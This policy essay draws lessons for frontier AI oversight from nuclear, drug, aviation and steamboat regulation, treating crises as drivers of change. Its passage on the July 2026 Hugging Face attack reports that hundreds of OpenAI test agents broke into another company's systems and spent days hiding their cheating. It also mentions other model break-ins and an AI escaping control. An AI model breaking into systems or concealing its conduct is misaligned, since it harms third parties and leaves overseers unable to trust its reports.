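A reactor shuts down automatically, or scrams, when its protection system detects something outside safe limits. A scram means the protection worked, but a plant with many scrams usually has poor equipment or poorly trained staff. INPO's 2007 report gives these figures for American plants.

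| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns per plant each year | 6 at a typical plant | None at most plants |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | More than 91% |
| Staff's total radiation dose | | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

INPO was describing its own success, and other things changed in those years. The NRC had become stricter, and in the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep plants running. Output was about 66% of the maximum in 1990 and 88% in 2000, so most of the gain came more than a decade after INPO's founding. There is some evidence that INPO contributed. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts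 Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 95 reactors have run for 47 years, for a total of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the 3/N formula used for aircraft, we can be 95% confident only that meltdowns happen less than once in 1,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 95 reactors, that would still allow one every 16 years. Regulators therefore have to count lesser events, such as emergency shutdowns (scrams), to tell whether safety is improving.

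Serious problems can go unnoticed even when the figures are good. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed the hole. INPO partly blamed a weak safety culture at the plant, and its teams have evaluated safety culture at every plant since.

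Developers of frontier AI have no agreed equivalent of the scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, that they can count. OpenAI's 80 or more alleged losses of control could reflect poor safety or honest reporting, and nobody can tell which without a common definition and similar figures from its rivals.

### When an industry can police itself

Four of the eight lessons that Simpson and colleagues draw come from nuclear power. They base their case for voluntary bodies on the expertise and resources that AI companies already have, but two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators.

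To explain why INPO succeeded where many industry bodies fail, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) lists peer pressure, shared dependence on fragile public trust, and a constant threat of government action. It draws on a 1997 study by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees. Trout's 2025 article also stresses INPO's link with insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the article.

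Reactor owners realised after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other", because another accident could turn the public against all of them. A federal law had made every owner help pay for a major accident at any other plant since 1975, but this shared liability did not lead them to create an effective body to check on one another until an accident happened.

AI developers also depend on one another's conduct, though less completely. The Hugging Face attack damaged trust in the whole industry, but California sued only OpenAI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model of two rival firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends all profits for both. Both eventually stop the research if, besides sharing this risk, each can monitor the other precisely enough, but each would prefer to stop second.

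Peer pressure is harder to arrange among AI developers. In INPO's early years, most utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that could help win that company's customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. Trout also expects antitrust law and distrust between competitors to get in the way. The outside assessors now working at Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid some of these problems, but they do not rate every developer on the same scale.

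The Frontier Model Forum does not list inspecting or rating members among its main tasks. According to Lawfare, nearly every major developer belongs to the Forum, but it has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

The threat of government action has become more credible. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach would not work, and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported outside testing before release. But the NRC can revoke a particular plant's licence under published rules, while the US government intervened in AI in June without such rules.

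Insurance gives AI developers little reason to submit to inspection, because they can operate without cover for catastrophes. Trout suggests requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a company they own jointly. That insurer could then make inspections a condition of cover. The insurer would need some public support, since Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion.

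Frontier developers only partly meet the conditions that helped INPO. The closest match is the threat of regulation. They also share some reputational risk, but they have no system of mutual inspection and no insurer that requires one.

The nuclear industry may soon show what happens when these conditions weaken. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor types had joined INPO's supplier programme. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor and see little benefit in membership. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, partly because its chairman, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's own safety culture strong. He describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

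The NRC has also lost some of its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and demanded faster licensing. A 2024 law had already made the NRC change its mission statement so that licensing would not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy criticizes this change and compares it with the conflict of interest that ended the AEC, while supporters see it as a correction of excessive caution. The NRC has moved partway back toward the promotional role that Congress separated it from in 1974.

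The capacity of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also risen and fallen. In the early 2000s Congress raised its budget by two-thirds so it could handle an expected wave of new reactors, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). That wave did not come, and the NRC shrank again.

### What IAEA inspectors could not see

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and governments founded it in 1957. Its inspection powers grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections, known as safeguards, covering all their nuclear material. The IAEA issued its model agreement for these comprehensive safeguards in 1972.

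Under such an agreement, a government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh or measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. If everything matches, the IAEA concludes that the government has not diverted any of the material it declared.

Iraq had such an agreement and passed its inspections while it was running a large secret weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The inspectors were checking whether Iraq's declared material was where Iraq had said it would be, and it was, so Iraq would have passed more inspections of the same kind.

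According to *International Safeguards*, the 1972 model agreement gave the IAEA legal power to make special inspections in principle, but political pressure confined inspectors to agreed points at declared sites and discouraged them from asking about anything else. Many people also misunderstood the extent of the IAEA's powers. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* describes how the agency's 1992 decisions reaffirmed that agreements based on this model had always been meant to cover undeclared material.

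The discovery came only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations sent in inspectors with far greater rights. They also had tips from governments with satellite images. According to an IAEA report, Iraqi staff moved equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. The inspectors photographed the equipment and concluded that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnets. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to the enrichment but called it peaceful.

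The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, so on 15 May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, let inspectors visit more places at short notice, and allow them to take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

The protocol is voluntary, so it spread slowly. The IAEA's board had approved agreements with 46 countries by the end of 1999. The Congressional Research Service (2017) counted 129 in force 20 years after the protocol's adoption, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 in December 2021.

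Better detection did not always lead to control. In 1992, IAEA measurements were inconsistent with North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused the special inspection that the agency then requested, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

An auditor who examines only the models and documents that a frontier AI developer provides has the same weakness as the inspectors in Iraq. METR's October review of Anthropic, for instance, could not have found a hidden model, though there is no sign that one existed. To find one, an auditor would have to look for evidence that the developer did not select, such as complete records of how it used its computing power.

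### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power think that regulators drove up the price of reactors without making them much safer. *Securing Leadership Through SMR* argues that the NRC became fixated on safety and neglected the benefits of clean, affordable power. Devanney, another critic, praises INPO's inspectors as experienced operators who knew where to look and dismisses the NRC's as paperwork pushers.

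The critics are partly right about the history. Trout finds that the regulatory reaction to Three Mile Island severely hurt the industry's profits and slowed its growth. When the NRC stopped issuing operating licences, companies with nearly finished plants had to keep paying interest while the plants earned nothing. But Walker and Wellock report that utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978, the year before the accident, so the rules that followed cannot have started the collapse. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

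Some costly requirements clearly made reactors safer. American plants have a containment building, a shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. At Three Mile Island the building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building, and contamination spread across much of Europe.

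Overseeing how companies ran their plants may have saved money. A plant that produces 91% of its maximum output makes 44% more electricity than one that produces 63%. INPO's 2007 budget was about $800,000 per reactor, or around $1.25 million in today's money. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that even a simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) costs roughly $10 million, so preventing one would pay for about eight years of INPO's work at that reactor.

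The objection therefore applies most to detailed construction rules, especially those that changed while a plant was half built, and least to regular inspections of how people run the plant. Audits of frontier AI would cost each developer a few million dollars a year, which is closer to INPO's dues than to the price of a containment building, though a long wait for a licence could cost far more.

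### Was the world shocked into control?

Historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the popular account, in which the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, is too simple. Building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade, and several people involved doubted that anyone could stop the spread. Eisenhower also wanted the IAEA to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most reliable ones.

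The dates support Röhrlich. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force almost 25 years after Hiroshima, and the comprehensive safeguards that followed did not stop Iraq from hiding a weapons programme. After the programme was discovered, governments took six years to agree on a protocol that each of them could decline.

Three Mile Island fits the popular version better, because nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. The owners were a few dozen US companies under the same regulator, and each stood to lose its investment if another company's plant had an accident. By contrast, the governments that negotiated international nuclear safeguards included rivals that wanted to inspect others more closely than they were inspected themselves.

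### How long each stage took

The lags in this table run from the date each body came into existence. For the AEC, that is 1954, when it became responsible for the safety of private reactors.

| Stage | AEC, then NRC | INPO | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1954 | 1979 | 1957 |
| Capacity | After 1979, with inspectors at every plant and an office to study operating data (about 25 years) | By 1983, when it began rating overall performance (4 years) | 1970s, with inspections under the treaty (about 15 years) |
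| Authority | 1954 in law, 1975 without a duty to promote the industry (21 years) | None of its own, but it can draw on the insurer and the NRC | 1972 for comprehensive agreements (15 years), 1997 for wider access where countries accept it (40 years) |
| Effect | Clear by the 1990s, but hard to separate from INPO's (about 40 years) | Clear by the 1990s (10 to 20 years) | 1992, when it detected North Korea's false declaration (35 years) |

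The date when the IAEA began to have an effect is debatable. Its inspections may have deterred some governments from diverting declared material long before 1992, but nobody can measure how many bombs this prevented.

Like aviation's safety team, INPO joined an industry that already had a regulator with the power to shut companies down. It also began with the experience of about 70 working reactors, and its members had just seen how much an accident could harm them. These advantages may explain INPO's much shorter lag, so the lag does not show that private bodies mature faster than public ones.

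## Steady accumulation or bursts after crises

Some of the biggest improvements in aviation and nuclear oversight followed accidents. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency after the Grand Canyon collision, and reactor owners founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, oversight may improve little in a year without an accident, even if institutes and committees work hard.

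### Why policy changes when it does

In 1993 the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described policy as long periods of stability broken by sudden change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Governments receive many more warnings than they can deal with, so they neglect most problems for years. When a problem finally gets their attention, they have a lot to catch up on and often change a great deal at once.

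Budgets are a good test of the theory because they show a government's priorities in numbers. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that yearly spending changes in many Western democracies included more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would. Changes would roughly follow a bell curve if officials made small adjustments in response to many separate pressures. In most of these countries, increases were more abrupt than cuts.

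This method pools the yearly changes and ignores their order, which matters when asking whether growth accumulates steadily. US federal housing assistance went from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, grew from $19 billion to almost $500 billion between 1967 and 2014 without any such jump. Across 60 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2014, about 65% of yearly changes belonged to a run of at least four years in one direction. But the changes within those runs were uneven, and a budget can rise year after year and still get most of its growth from a few large steps. About a fifth of the long runs of growth produced 80% of the increase.

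John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington, explained in 1984 why some crises lead to laws and others do not. Officials have to notice a problem at a time when someone has already worked out a solution and political conditions favour action. A "policy window" then opens briefly, and people who have promoted the solution for years present it as the answer to the problem.

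Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that draws attention to a problem, but also for powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland used it more narrowly in *After Disaster*, his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could come. It affects a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

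In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) called that earlier theory "at best incomplete" because it implied that disasters more or less automatically teach governments what went wrong. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee change. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), policy windows tend to open after several similar events and seldom after just one. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act a year later. School shootings get at least as much attention but don't often change the law, because each side uses them to promote its own explanation.

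*Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, focuses on changes that are hard to notice in any single year. Officials can add new rules on top of old ones, as the EU did when it supplemented the AI Act with a code of practice. They can leave a rule alone while circumstances change its effect, which is happening to thresholds based on training compute. They can also use an old law for a new purpose, as in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls and California used its Unfair Competition Law. Both acted suddenly, but with powers that legislators had built up over decades.

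### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law shows how slow preparation and sudden change can combine. By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to replace a weak law from 1906. Its staff put together an exhibition of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. Congress held hearings on reform bills in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but passed none of them.

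In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug without testing its safety. The solvent was a close chemical relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act about eight months later, on 25 June 1938. FDA's *Part II*, from the agency's own history, credits the public outcry with strengthening the bill and getting it through Congress. The act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Much of the rest of the act, such as the rules on cosmetics and factory inspections, had been proposed years earlier and had little to do with the deaths.

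Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the usual account of such laws the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the dangers of an unregulated market, the public gets angry, and politicians respond with regulation. The narrative leaves out the hearings Congress held two to four years before the deaths.

The next big change also began before the tragedy that people associate with it. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959, mainly over their high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. By the summer of 1962 other senators had weakened it. On 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy signed a stronger bill less than three months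 later.

The new law's best-known requirement was proof that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using powers that dated from 1938. The requirement passed because it was already in Kefauver's bill. The bill's measures to reduce prices, his original aim, were largely dropped.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has described how FDA officials gradually built up staff, scientific methods and a reputation for expertise in the 24 years between these laws. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of that history in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, emphasises how officials used their opportunities to expand the agency's influence. By either account, the FDA could do much more with a new power in 1962 than in 1938.

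We can't tell from two famous cases how often a disaster helps pass a bill that was already drafted. Historians write less about disasters that happened when no bill was ready, or about draft bills that weren't followed by a disaster.

### What followed the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that worse could happen. But nobody died, and much of the detail came out over the following weeks. METR president Chris Painter told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. He also said that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

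Politicians reacted quickly. By 23 July members of the US House had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Britain's AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 10 September Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Democrats also sent the company questions, according to the headline of ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

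Most of the measures that followed used something that already existed.

| What followed | When | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act introduced | 23 July | A 269-page draft from June |
| The EU's first requests for information | August | Powers and a start date in the AI Act of 2024 |
| White House accord | 29 September | Outside assessments at several developers, and companies' usual financial controls |
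| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sues OpenAI | 29 September | California's law on access to computers |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Laws on unfair competition and public nuisance |

FRONTIER and the EU's requests would probably have come at about the same time without the attack. The attack gave the EU something specific to ask OpenAI about and prompted both lawsuits.

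Campaigners also connected the attack to proposals they already supported. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that "this summer's wave" of incidents required a strong response. They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. California's legislature had already voted for annual audits in 2024, before any attack by an AI agent.

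By early December Congress had still passed nothing. In Kingdon's terms, it had a visible problem and more than enough solutions, but the politics were unfavourable. In September Trump called the danger a "hoax", and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. At the hearing on 30 September, Republican Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet tightly, would let rogue AI agents operate freely.

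Birkland describes this kind of argument as typical. Supporters of a new measure hurry to act while people are alarmed, and opponents try to slow the debate until attention turns to costs. The accord suited opponents of legislation because it was quick and created no legal duties. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

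It is too early to call the attack a failed focusing event. Birkland looks for effects in the two years after an event, which in this case run until July 2028. Congress took about 26 months to legislate after both the Grand Canyon collision and the first 737 MAX crash. The politics have also changed, since Democrats won control of the next Congress in November. Outside Congress, some campaigners want to go further than any of the bills. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

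### Twenty-four steps since 2023

The attack may not be typical of how oversight of frontier AI advances. The table lists 24 steps forward since the start of 2023.

| Period | Institutes | Laws and enforcement | Standards and commitments | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK taskforce (April), UK and US institutes (November) | China's rules on generative AI (July), Biden's executive order (October) | NIST framework (January), ISO/IEC 42001 (December) | |
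| 2024 | EU AI Office (January), first meeting of the international network (November) | EU AI Act (May), South Korea's AI Basic Act (December) | Companies' commitments in Seoul (May) | |
| 2025 | | SB 53 (September), RAISE Act (December) | EU code of practice (July) | METR's review of a sabotage report (October) |
| January to mid-July 2026 | | Trump's order on access to models (June) | | METR's assessment of four developers (February and March) |
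| Late July to early December 2026 | Extra £120 million for the UK institute (October) | First EU requests (August), California's suit (November) | First harmonised EU standard (October) | Accord (September), METR staff inside Anthropic (October), OpenAI's embedded assessors (November) |

One simple rule is to call a step crisis-driven if it came within six months after the public learned of a sudden harm or near miss involving frontier AI. By this rule, seven of the 24 steps were crisis-driven. The only clear trigger came in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. These count as one crisis because the disclosures came within weeks of each other.

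Some steps would meet the rule by chance. By early December, the six-month window had been open for about four and a half of the 47 months since January 2023, just under 10%. If the steps were randomly timed, two or three would be expected in the window, and the probability of seven or more would be roughly 1 in 170. The earlier steps came at a fairly even pace, with six in 2023, five in 2024 and four in 2025, and the rate after the attack was about four times higher.

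That calculation exaggerates the effect of the crisis, because timing does not prove a connection. The EU's standard had been in preparation since 2023, and the AI Act had already set the date its enforcement powers would begin, so these two steps should not be counted. The lawsuit was a direct response to the attack. The accord probably was too, since it requires companies to make sure their models do not break into other systems, though AI companies had also been giving public warnings that month. The other three steps could be responses to the crisis or continuations of earlier work. METR, for example, had been getting closer access to developers since 2025. Between two and five of the 24 steps (about 8% to 21%) therefore look like responses to the crisis.

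The result would be almost meaningless if alarming advances counted as crises along with accidents. This broader definition would add the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in January 2025. The three windows together would cover a third of the period, so about eight steps would meet the rule by chance. Ten steps would actually meet it, but random timing would produce ten or more about a quarter of the time.

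Many of the steps before 2026 have a more ordinary explanation in the political calendar. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the summit at Bletchley Park, and 16 companies made their commitments at the summit in Seoul. The AI Act set a deadline for the code of practice, and governors have to sign or veto bills within a fixed time. Like a crisis, these summits and deadlines forced people to finish work they might otherwise have put off.

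### The reversals of 2025

A list of steps forward leaves out the losses, and 2025 had several.

- In January, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the first day of the new administration.
- In February, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.
- In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute and took "safety" out of the title.
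- In November, the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.
- In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

None of these reversals followed an AI accident. The American ones followed an election, and the European ones came as politicians worried that regulation made Europe less competitive. Oversight can therefore weaken in bursts as well as strengthen. Two of the four steps forward that year were state laws that had lost their strictest provisions, so it is unclear whether oversight was stronger at the end of 2025 than at the beginning.

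Seven weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) warned that the order was in peril. It argued that safety advocates had asked for too much when ChatGPT drew political attention to AI. In its account, they proposed rules for dangers that had not appeared yet, which meant immediate burdens for distant benefits, and they provoked an organised opposition that would be better prepared the next time. Leicht thought they should have concentrated on building and protecting safety institutes, because these gained expertise without making many enemies.

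Events since then support this advice only in part. Britain's institute has grown, but the American one became weaker even though it had no power to regulate anyone. The early bills were also useful. SB 1047 failed, but the federal bills of late 2026 contain stronger versions of its ban on risky releases and its audit requirement. Leicht expected medium-sized accidents to raise awareness anyway. Events in the summer of 2026 did raise it, and by then people had drafts to work from.

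### What an average year would add

A small model shows what bursts mean for the value of one more year. Let S be the present strength of oversight, measured as the number of dangerous releases it would stop out of ten. Crises arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and each one adds J to S. Between crises, oversight loses a fraction δ of its strength each year, as staff leave, governments cut budgets and models outgrow the tests. The expected gain in a year is then:

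expected yearly gain = λJ − δS

Suppose oversight now stops four releases in ten and loses 10% of its strength a year. Suppose also that there are two crises every five years, and that after each one oversight stops three more releases in ten. The expected gain over the next year is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 releases in ten. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of them.

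The average gives a poor idea of a typical year.

| Crises in the year | Probability | Change in S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | −0.4 |
| One | 27% | +2.6 |
| Two or more | 6% | +5.6 or more |

Oversight gets slightly weaker in two years out of three. Nearly all the progress comes in the other years, when a crisis happens, so the gain from a single extra year depends largely on whether it includes one. Over five years, the chance of at least one crisis rises to 86%, and the result depends less on luck.

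J is the most useful number to change because it depends on preparation. A government with a finished draft, trained inspectors and working tests can turn a few weeks of attention into a lasting institution, while one without them may get only a hearing and a promise. If J is 1 instead of 3, the expected gain is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0, and oversight does not get stronger on average. The SAFE AI Act would need its 18-month delay largely because this preparation is missing.

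A quiet year can also be worth more than it seems. If preparation during that year raises J from 3 to 3.5, it adds 0.2 to the expected gain of every later year. This benefit would not be visible until the next crisis, and a critic could point out that the institutes had spent another year's budget while oversight got weaker. Oversight therefore grows both steadily and in bursts, since preparation is mostly steady but much of the authority comes in bursts.

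The model doesn't account for the upper limit of ten on S, which means J must shrink as oversight approaches that limit. It also leaves out losses, which can be as abrupt as gains, as when Trump revoked Biden's order. And it assumes that every crisis improves oversight. The frequency of crises is extremely uncertain. One crisis in just under four years suggests a λ of about 0.25, which would reduce the expected gain to 0.35, but a single event is consistent with anything from less than one crisis a century to more than one a year.

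### Rules made in haste

Some crises lead to bad rules. Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in July 1991, about two months after a series of dog attacks. The act banned four types of dog, which courts identify mainly by appearance. Between 1998 and 2018, the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled. The law targeted an easily visible feature, but most bites came from dogs without it.

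DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove a government has learned anything. After disasters, legislators pass many laws that only give existing programmes more money, without examining why those programmes failed. A better test of learning is whether the new law would have prevented the event that prompted it, or at least limited the damage.

The proposals to let officials shut down dangerous models do poorly by that standard. If OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, neither the company nor the government knew in time that a model needed shutting down. Better monitoring during tests and isolating the agents from the internet would have helped more. A shutdown power could still be useful in a longer emergency.

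Liability might also make developers more careful. At the September hearing, Hawley described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal laws are a poor fit for AI agents because such laws usually require proof of human intent. He urged them to consider making developers liable when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, whether or not the developers were careless. Such a rule would not need updating with every new model, so it is safer to write in a hurry than a detailed technical standard.

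Waiting for perfect rules is also risky, because the opportunity to legislate may end first. One compromise is to pass temporary powers quickly and make them expire unless legislators renew them after an investigation. Legislators would then have to reconsider the powers once they knew more, though they often renew such powers without much thought.

### Crises too large to learn from

Governments learn most from a crisis that is frightening, easy to understand and small enough to survive. Covid-19 was frightening, but neither easy to understand nor small. DeLeo and colleagues, writing when the pandemic had killed more than two million people, found that it dominated the news and the business of Congress but had not yet produced lessons that governments could apply to similar dangers. The pandemic developed over months and affected everyone, and officials were too busy managing the emergency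 to study it. The research covered only the first part of the pandemic, so some of the learning may have come later.

AI could cause harm in the same gradual way. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told the senators that AI is making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, though not necessarily making new kinds of attack possible. In one case, an attacker used an AI system to help try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A slow rise in such attacks might never include one shocking enough to prompt a law.

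At the other extreme, a pandemic started with an AI's help, or a model that permanently escaped human control, might leave no chance to apply the lesson. In the model, that kind of crisis has no positive J. Leicht concedes that the case for waiting until the dangers are more tangible is weaker if AI might go from harmless to catastrophic without big warnings first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators that the summer's incidents were "our warning shots" and that people might not be so lucky next time.

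Regulators can learn from more warnings if they also hear about the small ones, as they do in aviation. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many incidents with AI agents may never become public. California's reporting law may not cover even an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

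## How many years effective oversight may take

We can estimate how long frontier AI oversight will need by looking at how long oversight of other technologies took, or by adding up the likely time for each remaining step. Both methods need an end point, and AI has no agreed one. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* finds no accepted definition of adequate AI regulation and notes that the best-known indices mostly count laws and strategies. Bank regulators turned "banks should be safe" into minimum amounts of capital that an inspector can check, but nobody has done the same for AI. The estimates below use effect, the last of the four stages, as the end point.

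### How long other technologies took

*Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from June 2013, distinguishes regulatory delay, when a new product has to wait for permission, from regulatory lag, when people already use the product but the rules have not caught up. Software mostly faces regulatory lag. The notes put the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, more than six for self-driving cars, and about 30 for computer hacking. The hacking figure looks too high, because the notes date the first break-ins to telephone networks to the mid-1960s and the main federal law to the mid-1980s, a gap of about 20 years.

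The next table uses the dates in those notes and adds some older technologies.

| Technology | Start | First specific law or rule | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876, first patent | 1934, Federal Communications Commission | 58 |
| Steamboats | 1807, Robert Fulton's *Clermont* | 1838, first Steamboat Act | 31 |
| Aviation | December 1903, first flight | May 1926, Air Commerce Act | 22 |
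| Computer hacking | Mid-1960s | Mid-1980s | About 20 |
| Nuclear power | 1942, first chain reaction | 1954, Atomic Energy Act | 12 |
| High-frequency trading | 1998 | 2010, emergency trading halts | 12 |
| Self-driving cars | 2005, first success in a US military race | 2011, Nevada's law | 6 |
| Genetic engineering | Early 1970s | 1975, US research guidelines | About 3 |

The median lag is 16 years, but several entries depend on debatable choices. Congress put telephone companies under an existing railway regulator in 1910, and using that date would cut the telephone's lag to 34 years. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* gives nuclear technology a lag of only four years because it counts the 1946 law that kept the field under government control. Nevada's law, which Google had lobbied for, did more to permit self-driving cars than to restrict them.

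The starting date matters even more. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998, grew quickly from 2005, and became controversial after 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules to halt trading in any share that moved 10% in five minutes. The lag was 12 years from invention, five years from wide use, or five weeks from the first serious harm. In aviation, the lag was almost 18 years from the first passenger's death in 1908, but only about one year from the start of a profitable airline industry.

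Regulation of frontier AI came quickly by any of these measures. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and the EU adopted the AI Act almost seven years later. The Act came 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, a lag much like aviation's. The lag is negative if measured from the Hugging Face attack, which came two years after the Act.

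Passing a first law is easier than establishing working oversight, though, and the steamboat case in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) shows how long the gap between them can be. The 1838 act required owners to get an inspection, but did not define a safe boiler and asked only for "suitable" lifeboats. District judges appointed the inspectors and could not pick anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats, which ruled out many of the people who understood them. Each inspector applied a different standard. In 1852, Congress wrote detailed rules 33 days after a racing steamboat burned near New York and killed at least 70 people. Local officials still enforced those rules unevenly, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far too many passengers, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. A central inspection service followed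 in 1871, 33 years after the first act.

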